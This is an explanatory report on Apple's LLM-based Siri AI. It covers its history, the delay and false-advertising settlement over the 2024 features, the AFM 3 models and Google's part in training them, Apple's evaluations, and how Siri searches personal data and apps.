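# Apple's Redesigned Siri and Its Competition with ChatGPT and Other AI Assistants

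## What Apple announced and how Siri got there

Siri is the voice assistant on Apple's phones, computers and watches. Apple introduced it in 2011, and for most of the years since, people have used it for short spoken tasks such as setting a timer, making a phone call or checking the next day's weather. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced a replacement, Siri AI, which runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It released Siri AI on 14 September with iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system. In this report, "the old Siri" means every version before Siri AI.

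In July, between the announcement and the release, the market research firm EMARKETER argued in *Apple's new Siri AI aims to dominate personal assistant market* that Apple is setting Siri against ChatGPT and other assistants with two things its competitors can't match: billions of active devices and close access to the personal data on them. The firm argued that Siri AI only has to be the assistant people already have, and that many of those people have never opened ChatGPT. It did not argue that Siri AI is the cleverest assistant.

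EMARKETER's analysts did not quite agree on what sort of contest this is. Gadjo Sevilla called the new Siri "more like a fork in the road" than a takeover and said that Apple "is not competing in that space", apparently meaning general-purpose chatbots. Grace Harmon emphasized "scale and trust". Siri's history also suggests that many devices and a great deal of personal data are not enough to make a capable assistant. Apple had both long before 2026, but the old Siri remained a tool for timers and phone calls because Apple lacked software that could use the data, which took two attempts to build.

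### From fixed commands to language models

Dag Kittlaus and Adam Cheyer created Siri before Apple bought it. Both have long been thinking about what comes after the search engine. They are still waiting for their original vision to come true, according to the headline of KSL's September 2026 article *They created Siri before Apple bought it*.

The Siri that Apple put on the iPhone in 2011 handled a narrower range of requests. Speech recognition software turned a spoken request into text. A second program sorted the text into one of a fixed set of request types that Apple's engineers had prepared, and picked out the details that type required, such as the length of a timer or the recipient and wording of a text message. Siri then ran the code for that type and read out a reply, usually from a template. "Set a timer for ten minutes" worked because engineers had built a timer function and prepared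 the sorting program for the various ways people ask for one. If a request fitted no type, Siri returned web results or an apology. Engineers had to build another function for every new ability, and a request that combined two abilities generally failed unless they had foreseen the combination.

A large language model works differently. It is a neural network, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a passage. A model that predicts well can answer a question by producing a reply one fragment at a time. Developers don't have to list in advance the sentences a user might say, so odd phrasing matters much less. Follow-up questions work because the earlier exchange is part of the text that the model continues. Developers can also train a model for tool calling, in which it produces a structured instruction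 to other software instead of prose, for example to search the user's mail for drafts to a certain person. The other software runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

One of the requests in Apple's June demonstration, as EMARKETER described it, was "Add this photo to the email I drafted to my friend". This would have posed several problems at once for the old Siri, which would have had to identify the photo, the friend and the draft, then attach the photo. A language model can split the request into a search and an action and do each in turn. But it can also give a fluent, false answer or pick the wrong draft without any sign of trouble. Users usually noticed when the old Siri could not handle a request, because it offered web results instead.

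Siri AI uses both on-device and server models. An on-device model runs on the chip inside the phone or computer, so the request need not leave the device, but the device's memory limits the model's size. A server model runs in a data centre and can be far larger, but the request has to be sent there. According to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), some functions that depend on server models, including image generation, have daily limits. One likely reason is that each request to a server model costs the operator money.

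### The promise of 2024

Apple first showed a more personal Siri in June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developer conference. The new Siri was part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the generative AI features and models in its operating systems, and was supposed to draw on a user's own information and work across apps. In *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, the software developer and blogger Michael Tsai (2026) quotes the MacRumors reporter Juli Clover's account of what followed. Apple used the new Siri to sell phones, promoting it in ads and videos when the iPhone 16 launched in September 2024. It pulled the ads, which had been running for months, only after it postponed the features in March 2025.

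How close the features were to working in 2024 is disputed. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it that autumn. The National Advertising Division, a US advertising watchdog, concluded that Apple had falsely suggested the AI-powered Siri was already available, according to AFP's *Apple agrees to $250 million settlement over AI Siri claims* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

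Within days of the delay, Apple took Siri away from John Giannandrea, who had run its AI work, and gave it to Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro headset. In the same period, on 19 March 2025 (*Settlement Agreement*, 2026), Peter Landsheft sued Apple in a federal court in California on behalf of iPhone buyers. AFP quoted the plaintiffs as accusing Apple of promoting capabilities that "did not exist at the time, do not exist now".

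Rockwell's team finished the new Siri using outside technology as well as Apple's own. In January 2026, Apple agreed to bring Google's AI into its products, and *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC* (Nolan, 2026) cites the agreement as one reason Apple's shares were near record levels by June. The Siri features that were to use Gemini, Google's family of models, were delayed again, according to a 13 February 2026 post on Tsai's blog.

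On 5 May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the lawsuit, with up to $95 for each phone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Keyword, a news site, dates the settlement to December 2025, but the agreement reached the court docket only in May. Apple admitted no wrongdoing. It told Bloomberg Law that it had settled "to stay focused on doing what we do best" (*Apple Agrees to $250 Million Deal Ending AI Feature False Ad Row*, 2026). After a hearing on 8 July, the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

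The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, cites roughly 37 million eligible devices, so if every owner filed a claim, the fund would come to less than $7 a phone before lawyers' fees. Few owners will file, and the lawyers for the class expect those who do to receive at least $61.06 per device, the amount by which the plaintiffs' experts estimate buyers overpaid. Across 37 million phones, that overpayment would total about $2.3 billion, nine times the settlement. The case never went to trial, so the estimate is better read as the plaintiffs' opening position than as a measurement. Buyers can file until 21 December 2026, and the final hearing is on 24 February 2027.

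### Why Apple started again

Rockwell gave Apple's account of the delay in June 2026, at a session for journalists after the WWDC keynote. He said his team tore Siri down and "rebuilt it from the ground up" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). *项目负责人揭秘为何苹果 AI 版 Siri 姗姗来迟* (钟, 2026) gives a fuller version of his remarks. According to Rockwell, Apple had a working intermediate Siri in 2025, a modest improvement on the existing one with tool calling added, but held it back because it fell short of the product the company had in mind.

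MacTechNews' *Apple erklärt* adds that a second design already existed by then, and that Apple chose it over the quicker interim version even though it required much larger changes and Apple knew it would take far longer. The site sees Rockwell's remarks as an admission that Apple had first taken the wrong approach. In its view, Apple had known from early on that the original architecture only partly suited the purpose, and even the 2024 version of Siri was a set of extensions to it.

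The explanation is technically plausible. If a language model sits on top of a fixed set of request types, many requests still have to pass through those types, and the old limits come back. But the executive who made the decision gave this account at a press event for the finished product, and it covers 2025. It does not explain why Apple advertised the features in the autumn of 2024, before Rockwell had the job. It also does not contradict Bloomberg's "barely working prototype", since a system could barely work in 2024 and work acceptably a year later.

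### What Siri AI does

Apple presented the redesigned Siri at WWDC on 8 June 2026. The table lists its main functions as Apple (2026) described them that day, with Apple's examples.

| Function | What Siri AI does | Apple's example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal context | Searches the user's messages, mail, photos and other content | Finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message |
| Onscreen awareness | Answers questions about what is on the display | Suggesting what to bring after a text about a potluck, then adding a recipe to Notes |
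| Web answers | Looks up current information, writes an answer and takes follow-up questions | When and where to see the next solar eclipse |
| App actions | Carries out tasks in and across apps | Editing a set of photos and sharing them |
| Siri app | Stores past conversations and syncs them between the user's devices | Starting a chat on a Mac and continuing it on an iPhone |
| Camera and Visual Intelligence | Answers questions about what the camera or the screen shows, and acts on it | Splitting a bill with friends through Apple Cash |
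| Writing | Drafts, revises and proofreads text almost anywhere the user types | Drafting an email to a manager in the short bullet points the user normally sends |
| Voice and dictation | Speaks at an adjustable pace and turns speech into punctuated text | Setting how expressive Siri's voice should be |

Nolan describes Siri AI's understanding of personal context and of what a device's apps can do as the improvements Apple first promised in 2024. The comparison with ChatGPT depends more on the web answers, the long conversations and the separate app, which in Nolan's view lets Siri compete more directly with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The old Siri could look things up on the web but could not hold a conversation about what it found. eWeek's *WWDC26* (2026) describes the change as a move beyond traditional voice commands.

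Apple was careful about the comparison. *Apple joins AI race with updated Siri* (Weber, 2026) calls Siri AI the company's response to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It also quotes Reuters, which says that while rivals push AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), Apple "emphasizes practical features integrated into everyday tasks". That is close to Sevilla's fork in the road. Helping with a long piece of research and finding a hotel confirmation number call for different products, and Apple's examples are nearly all of the second kind.

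Apple announced several limits on Siri AI. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max, any model from the iPhone 16 on, or an iPad or Mac with at least an M1 chip. One iPad mini and the MacBook Neo also qualify, though neither has an M-series chip. The new voices and better dictation require newer devices; the only iPhones that had them at the time were the iPhone Air and the two 17 Pro models. Siri AI can search other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's search system. Apple also excluded all devices in China, and iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

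### A release that is still a beta

Developers could test Siri AI from the day of the announcement. The public beta followed in July, matching the schedule Weber quotes from The Wall Street Journal. A beta is a version released for testing before its maker considers it finished, and companies normally drop the label when the product ships. At its iPhone event on 9 September, Apple set the release for the following Monday and promised five more languages for October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. John Ternus had succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September.

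Apple released Siri AI on 14 September, 27 months after first demonstrating a personal Siri, and its announcement that day still described the product as "rolling out as a beta in English" (Apple, 2026). On 26 October the 27.2 software updates added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, which Apple also classed as beta, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026). Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese are due by the end of the year, according to an Apple notice reproduced in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026).

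In November the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman wrote that Rockwell might stop leading Siri during 2027, or leave Apple. Rechsteiner (2026) relays the report in *Bericht* and names the likely successors: Amar Subramanya, who used to manage AI work at Google, and Sebastien Marineau, who reports to Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi. Apple has not confirmed any of this.

According to the public record, Siri AI is still in beta in December 2026. Between 9 September and 13 November, Apple published headlines about the release and the new languages, but none about the end of testing. The beta label means that anyone comparing Siri AI with ChatGPT should expect it to change. It also lets Apple release an assistant it does not yet call finished to everyone who installs iOS 27 on a supported phone.

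## The five models and Google's part in them

Siri AI and the other Apple Intelligence features run on five models that Apple calls the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, or AFM 3. Apple described them in a research article on the day it announced Siri AI, and says it built them "in collaboration with Google". Two run on the user's device, and the other three run in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests.

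| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Any supported device | 3 billion, all active | Everyday text and image tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Newer devices with more memory | 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion active | Expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | Undisclosed | Most requests that go to a server |
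| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Undisclosed | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Undisclosed | Complex reasoning, tasks that need several tools |

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers. A dense model such as Core uses all of them for every piece of text it reads or writes. A sparse model such as Core Advanced stores many more than it uses for a given request, and the ones it uses are called active parameters. A model with more parameters can generally hold more knowledge and skill, but the chip's workload depends largely on the active ones. Apple therefore had reason to want many parameters in total but few active ones.

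Only some of the Apple devices in use can run Core Advanced. Among iPhones, only those with the new voices and dictation can run it. 9to5Mac reported in June that an iPad needs an M4 chip or later, a Mac needs an M3 or later, and both need at least 12 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Most iPhones don't have that much, according to the headline of TechSpot's *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM*. On an iPhone 15 Pro or a standard iPhone 16, Siri AI uses the smaller Core model and the servers. EMARKETER's "billions of active devices" therefore include many that can't run Apple's best on-device model.

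### Fitting 20 billion parameters on a phone

A phone stores data in memory and in flash storage. Memory, or DRAM, is fast but small, and all open apps share it. Flash storage, which holds photos and apps when the phone is off, is much larger but much slower. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes, the chip has to read the active parameters again. Apple says that ordinary large language models, including sparse ones, therefore need all their parameters in memory.

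The usual sparse design is called mixture of experts. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have two main parts. The attention part relates the tokens to one another, and the feed-forward block, which holds most of the parameters, then processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, engineers replace a feed-forward block with many alternative blocks, the experts, and add a router that picks a few of them for each token. This reduces calculation but not memory use, because the router might pick any of the experts for the next token.

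Fetching experts from flash for every token would be too slow. Suppose, for illustration, that each token needed a billion parameters not yet in memory, totaling 0.25 GB, and that the phone could read 2 GB a second from flash. The phone would spend an eighth of a second reading before it could produce each token, limiting it to at most eight tokens a second. If it fetched new experts only once every 32 tokens, the delay would average about four thousandths of a second per token.

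Core Advanced takes the second course. By Apple's account it works like this:

1. The device keeps all 20 billion parameters in flash.
2. When a prompt arrives, a small dense part of the model processes it and selects a set of experts for the prompt as a whole.
3. The device copies these "routed" experts into memory. There they join the "shared" experts, which are active for every prompt and so don't need to move.
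4. Together the two groups form an ordinary dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, which writes the reply.
5. At intervals during the reply, the model repeats the selection and the device swaps in any experts that have changed.

The high proportion of shared experts reduces the amount of data the device has to move. Repeated selection matters for long replies because the best experts for the opening may not suit what comes later. Apple also sets the number of active parameters in advance for each use. For speech and dictation, it tested the model with 1 billion active parameters, the bottom of the range. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* calls the result a variation on the mixture of experts. This is fair, but choosing experts at the prompt level is more restrictive than an ordinary mixture of experts, which can use different parameters for two neighbouring words.

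Apple has not said how often the model reselects. Julien Simon, who writes the newsletter The AI Realist, estimated in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (2026) that it does so about every 32 tokens, or some two dozen English words. He ran the model on a MacBook Pro and recorded which parts of which files the computer read and how much memory and power it used. He did not open the model's files, because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. His figures are one person's measurements on one laptop, but he published the scripts and data, so others can check them.

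### The research behind it

Apple says Core Advanced builds on Instruction-Following Pruning. Pruning means removing parameters from a trained model to make it smaller. Engineers normally do this once, then use the same smaller model to write code, translate and answer history questions. In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead prune the model separately for each prompt. Most of them worked at Apple, and they published the method a year before Apple's agreement with Google.

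They prune the feed-forward blocks. In its simplest form, such a block computes

F(X) = σ(XW₁)W₂

where X holds the numbers that represent the tokens, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned parameters, and σ is a simple fixed function. The first multiplication produces a long list of intermediate values for each token, and the second turns them into the block's output. The pruned version is

F(X, m) = (σ(XW₁) ⊙ m)W₂

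Here m is a list of ones and zeros, with an entry for each intermediate value, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If an entry of m is zero, the matching column of W₁ and row of W₂ have no effect on the result, so the computer can leave them out. The researchers choose the number of ones beforehand, which sets the size of the pruned model.

A separate, much smaller language model with 302 million parameters picks the ones and zeros. It reads the prompt, scores every intermediate value in every layer, and keeps those with the highest scores. This hard cut-off is difficult to train because a tiny change in a score usually doesn't change which values are kept. Hou and colleagues therefore trained with a softened version that used values between zero and one. This let them use errors in predicting the next token to correct the small model and the large one together. They trained first on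 ordinary text cut into chunks, using each chunk to select the parameters for predicting the next, and then on several million instructions paired with good responses.

Hou and colleagues started with models of 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters and pruned each to 3 billion for every prompt. For comparison, they trained an ordinary 3-billion model on 9 trillion tokens of text, against 5 trillion for the others. On three coding tests, the pruned 9-billion model averaged 42.0 percent, the ordinary 3-billion model 34.3 and the full 9-billion model 44.2. On a test of planning how to use software tools, which is close to what an assistant has to do, the scores were 45.4, 25.2 and 46.5, in the same order. The pruned model therefore got most of the benefit of the extra parameters while needing about as much computation to run as the small one.

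The gains were uneven. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, the pruned model scored 31.3, closer to the small model's 27.3 than to the full model's 38.6. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it did worse than the small model. Starting from 12 billion parameters helped on most tests but lowered the tool-planning score to 37.5.

Two findings suggest why Apple thought the method would suit a phone. Prompts on similar subjects activated similar parameters, and in the earliest layers almost all prompts did so regardless of subject, which would justify keeping a large shared portion permanently in memory. The researchers also tried selecting experts once for a whole task, based on a short written description of it. With this approach, the 12-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3 percent on coding, compared with 43.0 percent when they made a new selection for each question.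 A phone taking dictation could presumably keep the same experts loaded for some time.

Hou and colleagues did not test Core Advanced. They ran their speed tests on graphics processors, where choosing and loading the parameters took about 0.11 seconds, and read nothing from a phone's flash storage. They kept the same parameters active for the entire reply. Their most extreme case left a quarter of the parameters active, whereas Core Advanced uses between a fifth and a twentieth. The paper makes Apple's design credible, but the finished model needs to be tested to find out how much quality survives with a twentieth of the parameters active.

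### How much memory it needs

The memory a model's parameters take up, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Training typically uses 16 bits per parameter. Developers then compress the model by rounding the parameters to fewer bits, which is called quantization. Apple says it compressed the AFM 3 models "substantially" but does not give a bit width, so any calculation of their size has to assume one.

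Two bits per parameter is a reasonable assumption, because Apple used two bits for its previous on-device model. Each parameter can then take only four values. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) gives them as −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which the device multiplies by a common scale. Apple simulated the rounding during training so that the model could adjust to it.

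| Bits per parameter | All 20 billion | 4 billion active | 1 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 GB | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 4 | 10 GB | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 2 (assumed for Core Advanced) | 5 GB | 1 GB | 0.25 GB |

At 16 bits, the full model would need more than three times the memory of a 12 GB device. At two bits it would fit, but it would occupy over 40 percent of the memory that the operating system and open apps also need. The active part takes up about 8 percent at most. Keeping the full model in flash storage is therefore useful mainly because it leaves memory for everything else the phone is running.

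Simon's measurements are consistent with the assumption. He found a 4.95 GB file holding all 20 billion parameters, or 1.98 bits each. Shortly after a long request, the process running the model used 1.3 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte), about half of it for model data that stays loaded. Separate models that screen requests for safety used another 0.7 gibibytes. An open model of the same class, run in the usual way, used about 15 gibibytes. Core Advanced also needs memory for items not in the table, such as the text of the conversation and the image-processing component.

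By this arithmetic, the model would also fit on a device with 8 GB. Apple has not explained why it set the requirement at 12 GB. The reason may be the other software that must stay in memory, or the speed of the newer chips.

Heavy rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, Apple's 2025 on-device model fell from 67.8 to 64.4 percent when Apple compressed it to two bits. No comparable figure exists for AFM 3. The flash approach also uses storage that people pay for. Apple Intelligence needs up to 14 GB on newer iPhones, up from 8, as Christoffel reported in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (2026). The 6 GB increase is close to the size of the file Simon found. On some Macs the total exceeds 30 GB, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some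 Macs Running macOS 27* (2026), and users can no longer prevent the download.

### The server models

AFM 3 Cloud handles most of the work that goes to Apple's servers. It uses Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts, a design Apple introduced in 2025 to deal with delays between chips. Server operators usually spread a large model over several chips to make it fast enough, but the chips then have to wait for each other's results.

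With the standard method, each chip does part of the calculation in every layer, and the chips exchange results twice per layer. Apple's design divides the model into several smaller transformers, called tracks, which run side by side and combine their results only at the end of each block of layers. A model with L layers needs 2L exchanges with the standard method and L/D with tracks, where D is the number of layers in a block. With 48 layers in blocks of four, tracks need 12 exchanges instead of 96, a reduction of 87.5 percent. *Parallel Track Transformers* (2026), a later paper on the design, presents this reduction as a way to get faster answers from graphics processors.

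Every second layer has experts, and each expert belongs to a single track, so a chip doesn't have to wait for an expert on another track. The router here can choose new experts for every token because the servers keep all the experts in fast memory. Three of every four layers attend only to the nearest 4,096 tokens, which reduces the memory a long document takes up. The fourth attends to all the tokens.

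Apple compressed the 2025 server model less than the on-device one, to about 3.56 bits per parameter. It used a format made for video-game textures, which packs 36 parameters into 128 bits and which Apple's graphics hardware can unpack with almost no overhead. The model's MMLU score dropped from 80.0 to 79.2.

The 2026 changes are much less clear. Apple says it refined the design to make training more stable and to help the model reason about its input and recall it accurately. Better recall would help an assistant find one detail in a long email thread. But Apple doesn't give the parameter count or the number of tracks, and it reports no test isolating any of the changes, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the architecture and how much from more training or Google's help.

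The image model, ADM 3 Cloud, creates and edits pictures. Apple adds adapters, small sets of extra parameters, for particular jobs such as Spatial Reframing in Photos. Apple says least about Cloud Pro, the most capable of the five models, naming its hardware and purpose but not describing its architecture.

### What Google contributed

At a press briefing after the June keynote, Apple's executives gave more detail on what "in collaboration with Google" meant. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) relays their remarks from reports by 9to5Mac and MacRumors. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said Apple trained four of the five models, all except Cloud Pro, on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good responses. The four were then "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models".

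Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, a term that comes from MacRumors rather than Subramanya's published quotation. In the simplest case, engineers send many prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and train their own model to respond similarly. Their model keeps its own architecture and parameters but gains some of the teacher's ability. Apple had already used distillation in 2025, when it turned its small on-device model into a larger one with 64 experts and used that as the teacher for the final stretch of the small model's training. In 2026 the teacher was Google's Gemini, a far stronger model. Apple has not said how much Gemini output it used, or how good its models would have been without it.

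Apple says it did not train the models on users' private data or interactions, though the term "proprietary data" might suggest otherwise. It lists its sources as public information, licensed and purchased data, open-source data, material from dedicated studies and synthetic data. If that is accurate, personal data, one of the two advantages EMARKETER described, plays no part in making the models and can help Siri AI only when it answers a request.

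Apple trained AFM 3 on cloud TPUs, AI chips that Google designs and rents out, but renting the chips does not make AFM 3 a Google model. Apple had already used 8,192 TPUs to train its 2025 server model, well before the January 2026 agreement.

Simon found that Core Advanced's tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, uses the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Gemma 3, part of a family of models that Google lets anyone download. Apple's 2025 models had a vocabulary of about 150,000. Apple seems to have replaced its own tokenizer with Google's, which goes further than buying sample answers. One possible reason is that a shared vocabulary allows a closer kind of distillation, in which the student copies the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, not just the text the teacher writes. That would apply if the Gemini teacher used this vocabulary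 too. The tokenizer doesn't prove that Core Advanced began as a Google model, since anyone can train a new model with a published vocabulary.

Press accounts differ on how large Google's part was. Krause, in *Apple Foundation Modelle*, gives Gemini a "tragende Rolle", a load-bearing role. The MacDailyNews headline takes the word "none" from software chief Craig Federighi, who said, "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none." He added that Apple doesn't use the models Google deploys to its own customers or any of the Gemini app's code, and that Google Search isn't the basis for Siri's knowledge. These statements all concern the finished product. Federighi did not deny that Google had a part in training the models, and Subramanya described such a part at the same briefing.

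It is therefore wrong to describe the four smaller models either as Gemini under another name or as having no Gemini in them. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* offers a guess that fits the evidence better, which is that Apple had been working on Core Advanced for some time and added Gemini distillation to it. The pruning paper of January 2025 supports the claim about Apple's earlier work, and Subramanya's remark supports the claim about distillation.

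Cloud Pro's origin is less clear. Subramanya left it out when he described how Apple trained the others, and said its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". It is also the only one of the five that Apple optimized for Nvidia's chips. But Apple says all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialized them, which is evidence against Cloud Pro being a relabeled Google model. Apple does not say what the foundation consisted of or whether Google supplied any of it, so nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of Cloud Pro, Siri AI's most capable model, is Apple's own work.

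### Apple's own evaluations

Apple tested the models mainly by having in-house graders compare a new model's response to a prompt with its 2025 predecessor's and say which they preferred. The graders judged how well a response followed instructions, whether it was true and how well it was presented. For prompts with pictures, they also judged whether the model had understood the image. For dictation, they compared Core Advanced with Apple's previous system.

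The new models won every comparison, but the headline figures are easy to misread because graders often had no preference. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Apple's percentages, assuming that all the remaining prompts were ties.

| Comparison with Apple's earlier system | New preferred | Old preferred | Tie | New model's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
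| Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

Graders preferred Core to the old model by two to one, choosing it on 45.6 percent of prompts. On more than half the prompts, they either saw no difference or liked the old model better, so someone who relies on Core for short tasks may not notice much change. Cloud improved far more. Graders preferred its predecessor on fewer than one text prompt in eleven, and Apple says the gain held in every group of languages it tested. With images, Cloud's most common result was a tie.

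For Core's understanding of images, Apple says graders who had a preference chose the new model "more than 61 percent of the time." The 45.6 percent for text includes ties. Without them, the text figure is 66 percent, so Core improved less on images than on text.

Apple also had graders score responses one at a time. Overall satisfaction was about 36 percent higher for Cloud than for the 2025 server model, and Cloud Pro added roughly another 10 percent for text and 14 percent for images. These are relative increases, and Apple doesn't give the starting scores. A 36 percent rise could take satisfaction from 50 percent to 68, or from 70 to 95.

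The voice results are easier to interpret because Apple gives both scores. On a five-point scale, listeners rated the new voice 4.15 and the existing one 3.87. For casual speech, such as a text message read aloud, the ratings were 4.24 and 3.82. Apple considers a difference of 0.1 highly noticeable. This is good evidence that Siri sounds better, but not that it is right more often. Apple published results for Core Advanced only on voice and dictation, in both cases with 1 billion active parameters. It gave no figures for the model's general text ability or for the full 4 billion active parameters. In its guide for app developers, as Simon quotes it, Apple advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning.

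Apple does not state how many prompts or graders it used, or whether the graders knew which model was which. The models were still in development in June. Cloud's margins are wide enough that small samples are unlikely to have reversed the result, but they could have affected closer comparisons, such as Cloud Pro against Cloud.

A larger limitation is that Apple compared every model only with its own earlier systems, and the earlier server model was not strong. Apple's 2025 report did include outside models. In that report, Apple's server model scored 80.2 percent on MMLU, behind Meta's similarly sized Llama 4 Scout (84.9) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (85.7). Apple's small on-device model compared better, beating two of Google's Gemma models and losing to the slightly larger Qwen-3-4B from Alibaba. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an outside study, tested the earlier server model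 and found that, with one common way of prompting, it did noticeably worse than Apple had reported, and the gap to leading competitors was wider still. Winning 88 percent of decided comparisons against that model shows that Apple has improved a great deal since 2025, but not whether it has caught up with ChatGPT or Gemini, which have also improved.

The only outside comparison Apple has offered for AFM 3 is Subramanya's remark, made without numbers, that Cloud Pro is similar in quality to Gemini's frontier models. In June Apple promised a technical report with updated evaluations and benchmarks "later this summer", but it does not appear to have published one as of early December 2026. Simon noted in late October that Core Advanced also had no model card, the short document in which developers usually describe a model and its performance.

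## How Siri uses personal data and apps to handle a request

Apple says it doesn't train its models on users' private data, so Siri AI has to look up personal details, such as which restaurant a friend recommended last week, when the user asks. It then has to work through other apps to do anything with what it finds. For example, to handle "Add the restaurant Ana recommended to Friday's dinner," Siri has to find a message and a calendar event, then change the event.

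Apple's *Platforms State of the Union* (2026), a WWDC talk for developers, names three pieces of software that let Siri use personal data and apps. The Spotlight index organizes the user's content so that Siri can search it. The App Toolbox identifies the functions in installed apps that could serve a request. The system orchestrator coordinates the index and the toolbox with the language models.

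### One request from start to finish

Apple has demonstrated a request similar to Ana's. In Apple's *Keynote* (2026), a presenter planning a party asked Siri which dessert his daughter Maria had mentioned. Siri found her message about coconut cookies, put them on a menu and drafted a note to a group chat, which he approved. The demonstration doesn't show how the software produced these results, so the steps below combine Apple's documentation with inference.

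| Step | What happens in the Ana request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | The device turns the spoken words into text | Documented for newer devices, inferred for older ones |
| Planning | The orchestrator has a model split the request into two searches and one change | Orchestrator documented, the split inferred |
| Search | The Spotlight index returns Ana's likely messages and Friday's event | Documented |
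| Choice of model | A model on the device or a server reads the results and picks out the restaurant | Both kinds of model documented, the rule for choosing undisclosed |
| App action | The calendar app updates the event with the restaurant as its location | Update action documented, its use here inferred |
| Confirmation | Siri asks before changing an event that has guests | Documented as something Siri may do |
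| Reply | Siri reports the change and takes follow-up questions | Documented |

The steps probably don't follow a simple sequence. A model has to interpret the request before a search can begin, and a model has to read the results, so the orchestrator may choose a model more than once.

Apple assigns "agentic tool use and complex reasoning" to Cloud Pro, its most capable server model, but doesn't say whether two searches and a calendar change are demanding enough to be sent there. The length of the material may also affect where Siri handles a request. In a question session for developers, Apple (2026) put the on-device model's limit at 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, and the server model's at about 32,000 tokens. Ten emails of 500 tokens each would exceed the on-device limit. These limits apply to outside developers who use the models in their own apps, and Siri's may differ.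 Still, a short text from Ana could plausibly stay on the phone, while a long email thread about where to eat would have to go to a server.

According to Apple, the index and the App Toolbox work entirely on the device. But if a server model is used to find the restaurant in Ana's messages, the device has to send it those messages. Apple uses Private Cloud Compute to protect them.

### How the device finds Ana's message

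The Spotlight index is a catalogue of the user's content. The device builds it in advance, recording what each email or photo contains and where it is, because opening them all after each question would take far too long. Apple rebuilt the index for the 2026 releases. After the update, the device indexes everything already stored on it and then adds new items "almost immediately", according to Apple's keynote. Apple also admitted that its search had sometimes failed to show things that people knew were there. Such failures matter more now because Siri can't use a message that the search misses.

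A keyword search uses an index, like the one in a book, that lists the items containing each word. It returns the items that match the words in the query. Suppose Ana wrote, "You have to try Casa Lucía, the octopus is unreal." A search for "restaurant" and "recommended" would miss her message because it contains neither word.

Search by meaning, or semantic search, can find it. The usual method relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for pieces of text. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes a list for each item in advance and another for the query, then compares them:

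similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

q is the query's list and d is the item's. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. For example, using invented lists of two numbers, a query at (0.8, 0.6) and Ana's message at (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 0.96, while a message about a lost umbrella at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. Apple's developer sessions describe what its semantic search does but not the method, so its use of embeddings is an inference from common practice.

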